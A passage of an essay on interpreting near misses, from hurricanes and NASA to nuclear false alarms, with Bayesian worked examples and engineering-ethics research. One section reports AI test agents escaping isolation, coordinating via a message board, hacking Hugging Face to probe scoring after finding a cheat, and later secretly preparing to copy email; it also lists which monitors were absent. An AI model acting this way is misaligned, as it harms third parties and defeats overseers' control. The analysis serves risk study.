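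Sandman also points out that to most people a near miss looks like a false alarm, so they conclude that the safeguards were unnecessary rather than that they worked. A homeowner who believes the storm shutters saved the house will close them next time, but may not bother if he believes the storm was never dangerous.

### What happens after a real storm

People in these experiments knew little except what the researchers told them, so one paragraph about an earlier storm could have a large effect. Coastal residents also have forecasts, official orders and neighbours loading their cars.

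In the summer of 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast soon afterwards. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter asked residents how they had decided what to do, expecting that some might have stopped trusting the warnings. Dillon reports that they found no such effect, and that the needless evacuation for Bertha played only a minor part in decisions about Fran. This is a good reason to doubt that near misses change behaviour in real life as much as they did in the rover experiment.

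A more recent study of a near miss, *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024), describes telephone interviews with 871 residents of flood-prone parts of Florida. The interviews took place over five days in 2019, while forecasters thought Dorian might come ashore there. The storm never made landfall in Florida, and some months later 255 of the same people answered a second survey.

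Their average score for worry about flooding had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4. Their concern about the consequences and their estimates of the likelihood of a flood and the repair bill had also fallen, but by too little to distinguish from chance. This fits Dillon's view that near misses affect feelings more than estimates.

The finding fits other explanations too. People naturally worry more while a major hurricane is heading towards them, so respondents' worry may simply have gone back to normal afterwards. The survey had no measurement from before Dorian formed to check this against. Only 12 per cent of the people contacted for the first survey took part, and about half of those who did were 65 or older.

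The respondents also said they were more willing to take risks after the storm than during it, whereas willingness to take risks did not change in the 2015 experiment. The experiment only asked people to imagine a hurricane, so it may not have produced a change that real danger causes. Again, though, the respondents may just have been unusually cautious during the threat.

The gap between feelings and estimates is clearer in the first survey. Four in five respondents thought their home had at least a one-in-a-hundred chance of flooding each year, but 59 per cent disagreed that they were worried about it. A yearly chance of 1 per cent means about a 26 per cent chance of at least one flood over a thirty-year mortgage (1 − 0.99^30), if the years are independent.

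### What makes an organisation notice

An organisation can't learn from a near miss it doesn't recognise. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes a study, led by Dillon, of problems in NASA's unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010. NASA was more likely to recognise near misses, instead of counting them as successes, when its leaders emphasised safety over other goals and stressed the importance of the project.

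It makes sense that emphasising safety would help. The benefit of stressing a project's importance is less obvious, because people might be more reluctant to admit problems with an important mission. Madsen, who worked on the study, adds that talk is not enough, because employees are good at working out what their managers really value. An engineer whose boss praises safety but complains about delays will probably pay more attention to the complaints.

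These records can't prove that the leaders' emphasis caused the improvement, because leaders tend to talk more about safety after an accident, when engineers are likely to be more alert anyway. But in experiments by members of the same team, business students and NASA staff examined near misses more critically when they received messages that stressed a project's importance, their own accountability or the need to avoid risk. The connection in the records is therefore probably not just a coincidence.

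The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003 because a piece of foam had struck it during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on at least seven earlier launches without causing a disaster. NASA recorded relatively few near misses in the period when Columbia flew. The accident investigation board blamed competing goals of cost, schedule and safety, and concluded that "safety lost out".

Airlines have a better record. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, wanted to know how an industry with so few accidents could keep getting safer. They studied data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to Georgetown McDonough School of Business' *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*. Airlines learned from a near miss if it belonged to a recognised category that people knew had caused accidents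 before. They were less likely to learn from other near misses.

An airline has a limited number of investigators, so it makes sense to send them first to the kinds of event that have killed people. But the airline is still relying on past accidents to judge which near misses matter. This is a particular problem for a young industry such as AI, in which few kinds of failure have caused disasters.

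In March 2000, the pilots of Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California. The plane went through a metal fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Similar approaches had worked before, and Madsen and colleagues call the case a clear example of normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs because nothing has yet gone wrong.

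Counting near misses doesn't settle how to interpret them. Another study used surveillance equipment at four airports to count how often aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision. No aircraft collided on the taxiways during the month the study covered.

| Airport | Near collisions | Interactions between aircraft | Near collisions per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
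| New York (JFK) | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis–St Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |

The counts the business school gives don't support its claim that near collisions were 31 per cent more frequent in Atlanta than in Minneapolis. Atlanta had three and a half times as many near collisions as Minneapolis, but about 11 per cent fewer per interaction. Memphis had the highest rate, but its five events are too few to say much about one airport.

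Madsen and colleagues ask whether Atlanta's near collisions mean that it is more likely to have an accident or that its controllers are skilled at moving aircraft close together. To tell, somebody would have to examine the 21 cases and find out what kept the aircraft apart. The system worked if a controller saw the problem and stopped one of the aircraft, but not if a pilot happened to brake for some other reason.

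### Did leaders learn the wrong lesson from Cuba?

Nuclear crises are even rarer than air accidents, and the people who interpret them often took part in them. Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist who worked on the Chatham House study of nuclear near misses, argues that leaders and scholars are too confident that they can control such crises. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he attributes this overconfidence partly to a habit of leaving luck out of histories of these crises. If we remember the Cuban Missile Crisis as a success for skilful leaders, we naturally conclude that such leaders can manage the next crisis.

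American officials disagreed early on about whether skill or luck had resolved the Cuban missile crisis. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who had worked in John F. Kennedy's White House, wrote in 1965 that Kennedy's handling of it was "so brilliantly controlled, so matchlessly calibrated" that it dazzled the world. Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State who had advised Kennedy during the crisis, attributed the outcome to "plain dumb luck". In Tinsley and colleagues' terms, Schlesinger saw the crisis as a resilient near miss, while Acheson saw it as a vulnerable one.

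Pelopidas's argument fits the experiments well. People who read about Chris gave a manager credit for a mission that succeeded because of the sun, and presidents and their advisers probably judge themselves at least as generously. Unlike the students in the experiments, they also have reputations to protect.

But the experiments suggest that pointing out the luck may not be enough. The people who rated Chris had read that the craft survived by chance, and they still gave high ratings. Historians who want leaders to be less confident may also need to make them think about the harm that nearly happened.

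Leaders often don't know how lucky they were. Chatham House says that governments tend to play down nuclear accidents and that secrecy makes it harder for organisations to learn from them. When Kennedy's advisers praised his judgement, they did not know that B-59 had carried a nuclear torpedo. Even the Soviet commanders left the incident out of the report they drafted for Moscow. Tinsley, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, attributes organisations' failure to learn from near misses partly to bad leadership and partly to more basic psychology. With nuclear weapons, another reason is that people have often hidden the evidence.

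A difficulty with Pelopidas's view is that it is hard to check whether luck saved us, and attributing every avoided war to luck could be as mistaken as attributing it to skill. To show that it did, we need to identify something that nobody controlled and show that the outcome would probably have been different without it. If Ketov's account is right, the signalling officer who blocked the stairs on B-59 is a good candidate. The Petrov case is less clear, because his superiors would probably have recognised the false alarm without him.

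### "We almost died" or "someone will step in"?

Listeners can take a story about a hero as either kind of near miss. One may hear that Petrov saved us and conclude that we almost died, which is a reason to support better safeguards. Another may conclude that somebody sensible will step in when things get bad enough, so they can relax. A third may notice that Petrov's alarm was false and conclude that there was never any danger.

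The experiments with storms and spacecraft can't show which reaction is most common. Tinsley and colleagues studied good outcomes that depended on chance, and they explicitly set aside "last minute heroic efforts to avert crisis". That was reasonable, because an officer's judgement is not luck in the way that the angle of the sun is, but it means their results apply only indirectly to Petrov and Arkhipov. A direct test would give people the same story with one of two endings, either about what the missiles would have destroyed or about how well the officer did his job, and then measure how dangerous they thought nuclear weapons were and which safeguards they would pay for.

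The results suggest that the Petrov story should alarm people less than the story of the two bombs that fell in North Carolina. Details of harm push people towards the vulnerable reading, and the Petrov story contains almost none, since it ends with a relieved officer in a quiet bunker. The North Carolina story has no hero, so listeners can credit only a pair of wires. Nuclear weapons campaigners who want to frighten people may therefore be wrong to prefer stories with heroes. A hero may still make the story easier to remember, or give listeners a better idea of what to do.

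Frightening people isn't always the right aim, though. Treating a near miss as evidence that a system is resilient is a mistake when luck prevented the disaster, but it can be correct when a barrier did. If Podvig is right about the Soviet chain of command, the full Petrov story should somewhat reassure people about 1983.

A near miss stopped by a hero is hard to classify because the hero is partly a barrier and partly luck. Petrov's centre existed to check satellite alarms, so having someone there who might doubt one was part of the design, but it was luck that the officer on duty had helped to write the instructions. The story gives us some reason to trust such a system if most officers would have reported the alarm as false, and much less if only Petrov would have. To find out which is true, we would need to know how his colleagues handled the alarms on their own shifts.

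## How much should a near miss change an estimate of risk?

Suppose a historian found the alarm logs from Petrov's centre, and they showed ten false alarms in a decade when everyone had assumed there was one. A simple formula helps to work out how much this discovery should change an estimate of the risk of nuclear war:

expected disasters per decade = alarms per decade × chance that an alarm ends in disaster

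Learning about a near miss is a reason to think that events that could lead to disaster happen more often than previously thought, and also that they end in disaster less often.

Here is an example with invented figures. We expect one alarm per decade, and we think the system that handles alarms is equally likely to be fragile or robust. If it is fragile, 10 per cent of alarms end in disaster, and if it is robust, 0.1 per cent do. The average chance of disaster is about 5 per cent per alarm, so we expect about 0.05 disasters per decade.

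Then we learn of ten alarms from a single decade, all harmless. A fragile system had a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten alarms (0.9^10), while a robust one had a 99 per cent chance (0.999^10). Since we started with even odds, the chance that the system is fragile falls to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.99), or about 26 per cent. But we now expect ten alarms per decade instead of one, which raises our estimate of the risk by more than the lower chance of fragility reduces it.

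| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expected alarms per decade | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that the system is fragile | 50% | 26% |
| Chance that an alarm ends in disaster | 5% | 2.7% |
| Expected disasters per decade | 0.05 | 0.27 |

So we should be much more confident in the system and also expect five times as many disasters as we did before. Someone who already knew that there were ten alarms per decade would have expected about 0.5 disasters per decade before learning how the alarms ended, and would now expect 0.27. The logs should therefore worry a member of the public but reassure an officer who had seen the alarms come in.

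Safety professionals and the people they advise can misunderstand each other because they interpret near misses differently. Sandman (2014), in *Warning, or False Alarm?*, suggests that professionals think they know roughly how many near misses there are for every accident, so they expect more near misses to mean more accidents. Most other people have no such ratio in mind. Workers who have almost exploded a tank hundreds of times without ever doing so reasonably conclude that it takes a lot to explode the tank. Sandman says he has found no study that tests this explanation.

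A single near miss is weak evidence of how robust a system is. In the invented example, one harmless alarm lowers the chance that the system is fragile only from 50 per cent to 47 per cent. The Petrov story should therefore mostly change people's estimates of how often false alarms happen. Someone who had never imagined a false alarm could change their estimate a lot, but a specialist who already has a list of them should hardly change theirs.

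We also need to know why the alarms came to light. If a company makes it easier to report mistakes and the number of reports doubles, its work may be no more dangerous than before. Governments, by contrast, tend to hide nuclear near misses, so Bennett argues that a fuller list of known cases could help set a lower bound on the risk. Such a list sets a lower bound on the number of alarms. But the hidden alarms also ended without nuclear war, which is some evidence that alarms are less dangerous than the known cases suggest.

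### How much depends on one officer?

The chance that an alarm ends in disaster depends on the barriers it has to pass. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a false alarm has to get past an operator, a duty officer, a commander and a head of state, and that each believes it one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, one false alarm in 10,000 gets past all four (0.1^4). Without the operator, one in 1,000 would get through.

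An operator in this system who catches a false alarm has done his job well, but he has removed only a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster, because the other three safeguards would almost certainly have stopped it from causing one.

Now suppose that in 5 per cent of cases the other three follow the operator. If he believes a false alarm, it has slightly more than a 5 per cent chance of getting through, because the others either follow him or, much more rarely, all make the same mistake on their own. The chance that a false alarm gets past all four is 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001), or about one in 200. An operator who catches a false alarm in this system removes a one-in-20 chance of disaster, fifty times as large as before.

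How much Petrov mattered depends largely on whether the people above him would have checked the alarm independently. Officers who look at the same screen, have the same training and don't want to contradict each other may provide little more protection than one officer would. The Soviet practice of waiting for nuclear explosions was a better safeguard because it relied on different evidence, which sunlight on clouds could not produce.

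If everyone follows the operator 5 per cent of the time, adding even a hundred more officials could not bring the figure below one in 200, but adding a second instrument that works on a different principle could.

### Precursors in nuclear power and aviation

Engineers call an event a precursor if it completes the early steps of a sequence that could end in an accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread what was happening and cut off the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and someone worked out the problem after about twenty minutes. An engineer at the company that had designed the reactor asked for clearer instructions to operators, but the instructions had not gone out by March 1979, when much the same thing happened at Three Mile Island. That reactor was running at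 nearly full power, and about half of its core melted.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since run a programme to find such events. Its analysts take the failures that occurred as given and calculate the chance that the remaining barriers would have failed too. They count an event as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if at least one in a thousand. This lets them distinguish a broken pump with three working backups from one with none.

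A 1982 report from the programme used precursors from 1969 to 1979 to estimate the rate of severe core damage at 1.7 to 4.5 per thousand years of reactor operation. A 1975 study had added up the failure rates of individual parts and estimated a rate of about one per 20,000 years of operation. The industry's safety institute thought the 1982 estimate was far too high, but the precursors included combinations of human and mechanical failure that the earlier analysts had missed or thought very unlikely.

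In 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner bound for Dulles Airport misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people aboard died. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots had not heard about the near miss. In 1976, NASA began running a confidential system that let pilots from any airline report such mistakes.

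Bennett credits the study of incidents and accidents with much of the improvement in airline safety and anaesthesia. He adds that both fields have enough cases to study and that few people in them are trying to cause harm. Both fields also have enough accidents to show whether the risk estimates were roughly right.

### Hellman's teetering coin

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who helped invent public-key cryptography, wants to apply this method to nuclear war. His *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* compares each year since 1955 to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. The coin has landed on tails 66 times in a row. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, there would still be about a 52 per cent chance of getting through 66 years without a nuclear war (0.99^66). At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would be 94 per cent. This record is strong evidence against a risk of 5 per cent a year,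 but it can't settle whether the risk is 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

Hellman therefore looks at how the coin behaved before it landed. He thinks a coin that teetered on its edge in 1962 and wobbled in several other years is more likely to land on heads one day than one that always dropped straight onto tails.

Hellman illustrates this with Concorde, which had never had a fatal accident before July 2000. In the crash that month, a tyre burst, a piece of it ruptured a fuel tank, and the fuel caught fire and brought down the plane. Concorde's tyres had already failed between 10 and 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a tank. Hellman thinks an analysis of these precursors might have led to Concorde being grounded before the crash.

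He concludes that the risk of nuclear deterrence failing is currently on the order of 1 per cent a year. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of a nuclear war during the 85-year life of a child born today would be about 57 per cent.

The Concorde case shows how this method should work, because engineers could count tyre failures and look up how often leaking fuel catches fire. The nuclear probabilities are much closer to guesses. Hellman puts the chance that Arkhipov's submarine would have used its nuclear torpedo at around 25 per cent, partly because one of the two officers wanted to fire it. In Kosovo in 1999, a British general refused an American general's order that risked combat with Russian troops. Hellman suggests starting at 50 per cent for that confrontation, because one of the two generals thought the risk worth taking. But we only know about these cases because two officers disagreed,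 so they are a poor sample of what officers usually do.

Hellman's 2008 article shows how much such guesses matter. He estimated that events which could lead to another Cuban Missile Crisis happen about three times in fifty years, and that about one in three of them leads to such a crisis. He put the chance that the crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 per cent, and gave the same range for the chance that this use would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying these estimates gives a 0.02 to 0.5 per cent chance per year of a full-scale war that starts this way. The top of the range is 25 times the bottom, and the whole difference comes from the last two guesses.

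The coin comparison also leaves out half of the formula. If a coin often wobbles but always lands on tails, something may be pushing it that way. In the case of war, leaders may become very cautious once they realise how close they are to it. Sandman has a related worry about cases like Concorde. After an accident, investigators look for earlier warnings and nearly always find some, but nobody catalogues the warnings on machines that never failed.

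Even so, Hellman's practical conclusion doesn't depend on his figure being right. If the risk is ten times lower than he estimates, at 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of nuclear war over the same child's life is still about 8 per cent, which is more than enough to justify spending money to reduce it. He also points out that someone should have worried about Concorde's tyres whatever the overall risk of a crash.

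### "It almost happened"

Someone has to decide which events count as near misses, and experts tend to choose the ones that suit them. In the 1990s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists in history and world politics about claims that events had almost turned out differently. They were more willing to accept a claim when it fitted their theories. When their own forecasts failed, they often said that what they had predicted had almost happened.

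In a 2001 study, Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow found that experts with more faith in nuclear deterrence were less willing to believe that the Cuban Missile Crisis could easily have ended in war. We would expect some of this, because people who think deterrence works have a reason to doubt that it nearly failed. But in another experiment, Tetlock told experts about imaginary discoveries in the Kremlin's archives, and they showed bias by judging the same research methods more harshly when the discovery contradicted their views.

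Tetlock and Lebow also found that experts can err in the other direction. When asked to consider the many specific ways the Cuban crisis could have ended worse, experts came to think a worse ending more likely. Reading Hellman's three appendices of near misses may have the same effect, even if every entry is accurate. Deciding what counts as a near miss before looking at the records would partly remedy this.

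A different problem is that the worst disasters leave nobody to count them. Imagine 1,000 worlds that match the first example, except that any disaster kills everyone. Half of the worlds have fragile systems. After ten alarms, about 174 of the fragile worlds and 495 of the robust ones are left. None of the surviving worlds has a disaster on record, but 26 per cent of them are fragile and have been lucky. People who estimate the rate of such disasters from their own past will tend to set it too low, a problem that Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

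Some people go further and argue that our survival is no evidence of safety, since we could not have observed anything else. On that view, we should still think the system in the example has a 50 per cent chance of being fragile, and expect 0.5 disasters per decade instead of 0.27. The philosopher John Leslie had a good reply. If fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and he survives, he should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death. A nuclear war would also probably leave many survivors to observe it, so this problem affects estimates of nuclear war less than estimates of human extinction.

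### The breach of Hugging Face

AI companies now have warning incidents of their own to count. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages, then broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and took a limited amount of private data.

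OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices for a total of six days to study what the agents had done (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents had used a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, explains that the agents had already found a way to cheat on the test but wrongly believed the scoring system would notice. Most attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that none of this improved their scores.

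For Hugging Face, this was an actual security breach. It was a near miss only in relation to a worse disaster, such as an attack on a hospital or a lasting loss of control over an AI company's computers. Anyone who uses the formula has to say which disaster they mean.

The table shows what happened to each barrier, mostly according to OpenAI.

| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| Keeping the agents offline and apart | Failed |
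| Staff who noticed early signs | A team saw some in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not grasp their importance |
| Safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public products | Absent from the test |
| Automatic monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | Not running on the test |
| The agents' own training | Some refused to take part, but hundreds did not |
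| Hugging Face's security | Failed to keep the agents out, but detected them |
| OpenAI's security alerts | Worked on 19 July, several days after the attack |

The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the safeguards worked, so most of this account relies on the company's own statements. The account is at least unflattering to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that the company's technical report describes several missed warnings. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* adds that Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own before hearing from OpenAI.

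The barriers were far from independent, because several were missing at once when OpenAI did not extend its usual protections to this internal test. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's production instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These findings are useful, but OpenAI made them after it knew what to look for.

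The agents' mistakes were not independent either. The 1,200 agents shared what they found, so one that found a way out could help the others. One agent hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, then went ahead after another posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. This is the same problem as with the officers who follow the operator instead of checking the alarm.

### Counting incidents

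On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had told investigators about more than 80. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. OpenAI told NPR (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems broke into places they should not have.

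This resembles the first example, in which alarms unknown to outsiders came to light. If the complaint is right, the public should roughly triple its estimate of how often OpenAI loses control of agents in testing. It is somewhat reassuring that none of the 80 incidents led to a catastrophe. But a system with a 3.7 per cent chance of catastrophe per incident would get through all 80 without one about one time in twenty, even if the incidents were equally dangerous and independent, which they surely weren't.

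The record is also weaker evidence about future agents than about past ones. Sandman makes a similar point about nurses, who learn from experience that they can break the rules of infection control without infecting anyone. That lesson was fairly reliable until they treated patients with Ebola, where breaking the rules was much more dangerous. An AI company that has lost control of weak agents many times without serious harm could make the same mistake with stronger ones.

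Some reported alarms have nothing to do with AI. During a run of computer failures in November, Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, said a technology industry contact suspected superintelligence, although Mullin himself was 98 per cent sure the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports more ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug. If we counted these failures as AI incidents, we would overestimate how often such incidents happen and underestimate how dangerous each one is.

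### A warning or a failed test?

OpenAI calls the July breach a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, agrees but is more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the breach feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She is describing how far the agents' behaviour had changed, not the probability of a takeover. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months, and that they could then bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to catch them.

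In the Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell also treats the breach as a sign of worse to come and warns that such events could easily happen in financial markets.

Other experts think the test was badly run. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that very basic engineering practices would have prevented the breach. She thinks talk of rogue machines helps OpenAI avoid blame and makes its products look powerful. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes a statement by Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, who similarly called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth before safety. Newport's *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?* attributes similar behaviour in the same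 test to the unpredictability of language models.

Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* quotes several experts whose views fall between these. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, says that such tests are routine and that OpenAI should probably have cut this one off from the outside world. But he expects people to look back on the breach as a turning point, because models are now powerful enough for a failed test to damage real systems.

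Tetlock would not be surprised that a researcher who has written about AI takeover for years sees a step towards takeover, while a safety engineer sees bad engineering. This does not make either of them wrong. Cotra lists five things she was wrong about before the investigation, a good sign that the evidence changed her mind.

Khlaaf and Cotra could both be right about July. OpenAI left out important barriers, and without them the agents did things that few people expected. The disagreement matters more for predicting future incidents. If Khlaaf is right that basic precautions are enough, serious incidents should become rare once companies take them. If Cotra is right, stronger agents will find ways around precautions that would have stopped the July agents.

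The evidence since then is mixed. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before people intervened. Detection had improved greatly since July, but stopping the agent still took too long. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them.

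OpenAI suspended its most advanced training for eleven days after the September escape. It later said the responsible approach was to train such models without internet access, using a stored copy of part of the web. Anthropic doubts that companies can imitate complex web research well enough this way. If OpenAI carries out the plan, it will be a fairer test of Khlaaf's view than July was. But Cotra's main fear is that the next agents will hide what they do, so fewer reported incidents would support Khlaaf's view only if outsiders could check the records.

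## Do moral exemplars change what engineers do?

People who tell engineers about Petrov or LeMessurier hope that someone who notices early signs of trouble, as some OpenAI staff did with the Hugging Face breach, would remember the story and keep raising concerns. Researchers have some evidence that stories about admirable people affect how listeners feel, and a little that they affect what listeners do, but hardly any of it comes from engineers at work.

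It is easy to mistake a moral exemplar's effect on what students feel and write for an effect on what they later do as engineers. A student could be deeply moved by a lecture on Roger Boisjoly and write an excellent essay about him, but ten years later sign a form she has not read.

### "Persons like that"

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski (2013) argues in *Moral exemplars in theory and practice* that exemplars not only motivate us to be good but also teach us what goodness is. She models her account on Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke's 1970s theory of how words such as "gold" get their meaning. People could talk about gold for thousands of years before anybody knew its atomic structure because "gold" meant, roughly, whatever is the same element as *that*, where "that" was a lump someone could point at. Scientists later found out what the lumps had in common.

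Zagzebski thinks "good person" works the same way. We use admiration to pick out people such as Confucius or St Francis, and by "good person" we mean someone like them, even if we can't yet say what makes them good. She defines other moral ideas by reference to these people. A virtue is a trait we admire in them, and the right act in a situation is the one they would judge best supported by reasons. We need both psychologists and storytellers to find out what these people are like, and Zagzebski compares stories about exemplars to a scientist's observations of a sample.

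On this view, the accuracy of the stories matters greatly. A student who learns what a good engineer is from the popular version of the Citicorp story is learning from a flawed example, because that version leaves out LeMessurier's help with the bank's cover story.

Immanuel Kant had already objected to this kind of theory, arguing that we have to judge a person by moral principles before we can know whether they are fit to be a model. Stueber (2023), in *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective*, takes up the objection and adds that we often admire the wrong people. We admire wealth, fame and physical prowess as well as courage, and admiration for Hitler helped bring about the Second World War and the Holocaust.

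Zagzebski replies that admiration is a guide only when it survives reflection. According to Stueber, Zagzebski's 2017 book says we should doubt our admiration more if we discover that someone acted mainly from selfish motives, or if people we trust do not share it. She accepts that we can be wrong about a particular exemplar, just as we can mistake some other liquid for water. But she thinks we could not be wrong about most of them, because good people are, by definition, people like the ones we point to.

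Stueber doubts that reflection can do this much. People mostly trust members of their own group, so a committed Nazi would not care that the rest of the world thought Hitler a monster. The same could happen in a company, where an engineer who wonders whether the founder deserves her admiration will probably ask colleagues, many of whom joined because they admired him too.

Zagzebski considers a group who point at brutal and greedy people when they say "good person", and concludes that they mean something different by "good". If so, they aren't wrong about their heroes in their own sense of the word. The argument that we can't be wrong about most exemplars then gives us no reason to tell them to admire different people, and we need some other reason.

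LeMessurier's case also favours Kant. Most people who know the full story admire his confession but not his misleading statements, yet admiration alone does not show which was right. Someone in his audience at MIT could have admired the "white lies" too, for sparing people a panic. We can tell that person why the lies were wrong because we already think engineers owe people the truth about danger.

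Stueber thinks we learn moral principles from the everyday practice of holding each other to account. He points out that three-year-olds already know it would be wrong to hit someone even if their teacher allowed it, long before they understand the idea of doing more than duty requires. But he agrees that exemplars matter, because they show that people can act well in extraordinarily difficult circumstances. This is a more modest role than Zagzebski gives them, but it is enough for most teachers of engineering ethics. An engineer who approves a joint she hasn't checked usually knows she shouldn't, but she may never have seen anybody stop a project to check one.

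Zagzebski also offers practical advice that doesn't depend on her theory. She admires Robert Falcon Scott, who died on his expedition to the South Pole. She has no wish to go there, but she wants to be the kind of person who could. She therefore advises us to try to acquire an exemplar's character before copying particular acts, which may be wrong for us. She also recommends imitating people who are better than we are, but not so much better that we can't see how to become like them.

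### Does feeling uplifted make people help?

Zagzebski assumes that admiring someone makes us want to imitate them. Psychologists have tested a similar idea by studying elevation, an emotional response to seeing a good deed. According to *Moral Elevation and Economic Games*, this response can include warmth in the chest, tears, more optimism about others and a desire to become a better person.

In 2010, Simone Schnall, Jean Roper and Daniel Fessler reported that people who watched an uplifting film clip spent about twice as long helping with a tedious task as people who watched a comedy or a neutral clip. Those who felt more elevation helped for longer, but feeling amused or happy made no difference. *How Can Prosocial Behavior Be Motivated?* describes another experiment, in which people gave more to charity after learning about acts of moral goodness.

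Some people respond more than others. In *A Behavioral Measure of Costly Helping*, researchers measured elevation in adolescent boys before and after showing them something uplifting. Elevation rose in every group, but patients with markedly callous traits averaged 7.1 afterward, compared with 9.2 for boys who were not patients. The boys who felt less elevation also gave up less to help others in a game. This suggests that an inspiring story may have the least effect on people who are least inclined to help, though it doesn't prove that the feeling caused the helping.

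The volunteers in these experiments faced a much easier choice than an engineer who has to tell her manager that a product is unsafe. Helping a researcher with a dull task takes a few minutes and pleases everyone, while stopping a launch can cost millions and make enemies. *Moral Elevation and Economic Games* notes that researchers had not systematically studied which kinds of helping elevation encourages. It also says that elevation makes people want to be close to others, which could even make an engineer less willing to start a quarrel. The volunteers in Schnall's experiments also helped soon after watching the film, but an engineer may have to speak up years after hearing about Petrov.

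### Exemplars within reach

Zagzebski's advice to imitate people only somewhat better than ourselves has been tested more directly. *Attainable and Relevant Moral Exemplars Are More Effective than Extraordinary Exemplars* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in South Korea on whether stories about exemplars led students to do voluntary work.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 59 undergraduates to three groups. Two groups read accounts by real student volunteers that differed only in the number of hours volunteered. For example, a student might tutor disadvantaged children for one hour a week in the attainable version and fifteen in the unattainable version. The third group read ordinary news stories. Six weeks later, 54 of the students reported how much voluntary work they had done in the past month, naming the organisations so that the researchers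 could check.

Students who read the attainable stories increased their volunteering more than those who read the news, but the difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 hour to about 13. The unattainable stories had no clear effect. When Han and colleagues compared the two kinds of story directly, the difference in hours could easily have been due to chance, although the attainable stories did better in a separate analysis of whether people volunteered at all.

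Even the clearest result of this experiment is hard to interpret, because both groups who read about volunteers also wrote letters urging their friends to volunteer, while the group who read the news did not. Writing the letters may itself have persuaded some of them. The unattainable exemplars were students with a lot of spare time, so the experiment provides little evidence about heroes.

The second experiment, which did include famous heroes, ran for eight weeks in moral education classes at a middle school in Seoul, where 107 pupils aged 14 completed the surveys. In two classes, pupils praised and discussed good people they knew, such as a teacher who volunteered and gave to charity. In two others, they discussed historical figures such as Mother Teresa, Martin Luther King and Cardinal Kim Sou-hwan, who had fought for democracy in Korea. About twelve weeks after the first survey, the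 pupils who had discussed people they knew were volunteering more often than the others, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

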